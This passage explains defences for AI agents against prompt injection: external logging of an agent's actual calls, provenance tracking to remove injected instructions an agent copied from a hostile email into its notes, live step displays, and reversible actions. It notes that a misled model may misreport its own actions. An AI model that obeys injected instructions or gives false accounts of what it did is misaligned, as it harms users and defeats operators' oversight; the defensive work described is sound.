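Some attacks will get past the policies and the person. NIST recommends monitoring and logging so that operators can identify attacks, act against the people responsible and fix the weakness. The log should come from software outside the model, because a misled model may give a false account of its own actions. Hossain and colleagues built an external recorder that stores the calls an agent actually makes, their effects and the origin of each file. When they used it to block actions automatically, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

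A log of where text came from also helps with cleaning up after an attack. Deleting a hostile email doesn't remove instructions that an agent has copied into its notes, as Greshake and colleagues' experiment with a note store showed. If the log links each note to its source, the operator can find and delete the copies. Logs can also help during an attack. Chrome lists each step as its agent works, and the user can pause the agent or take over.

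Recovery is much easier if the designer favours actions that a user can reverse. An assistant might move messages to a recycle bin instead of erasing them, or save a reply as a draft instead of sending it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can undo an action, and give a stronger warning or ask for further confirmation if not. A company can restore deleted files from a backup and replace stolen credentials, but it can't undo the leak of a private file.
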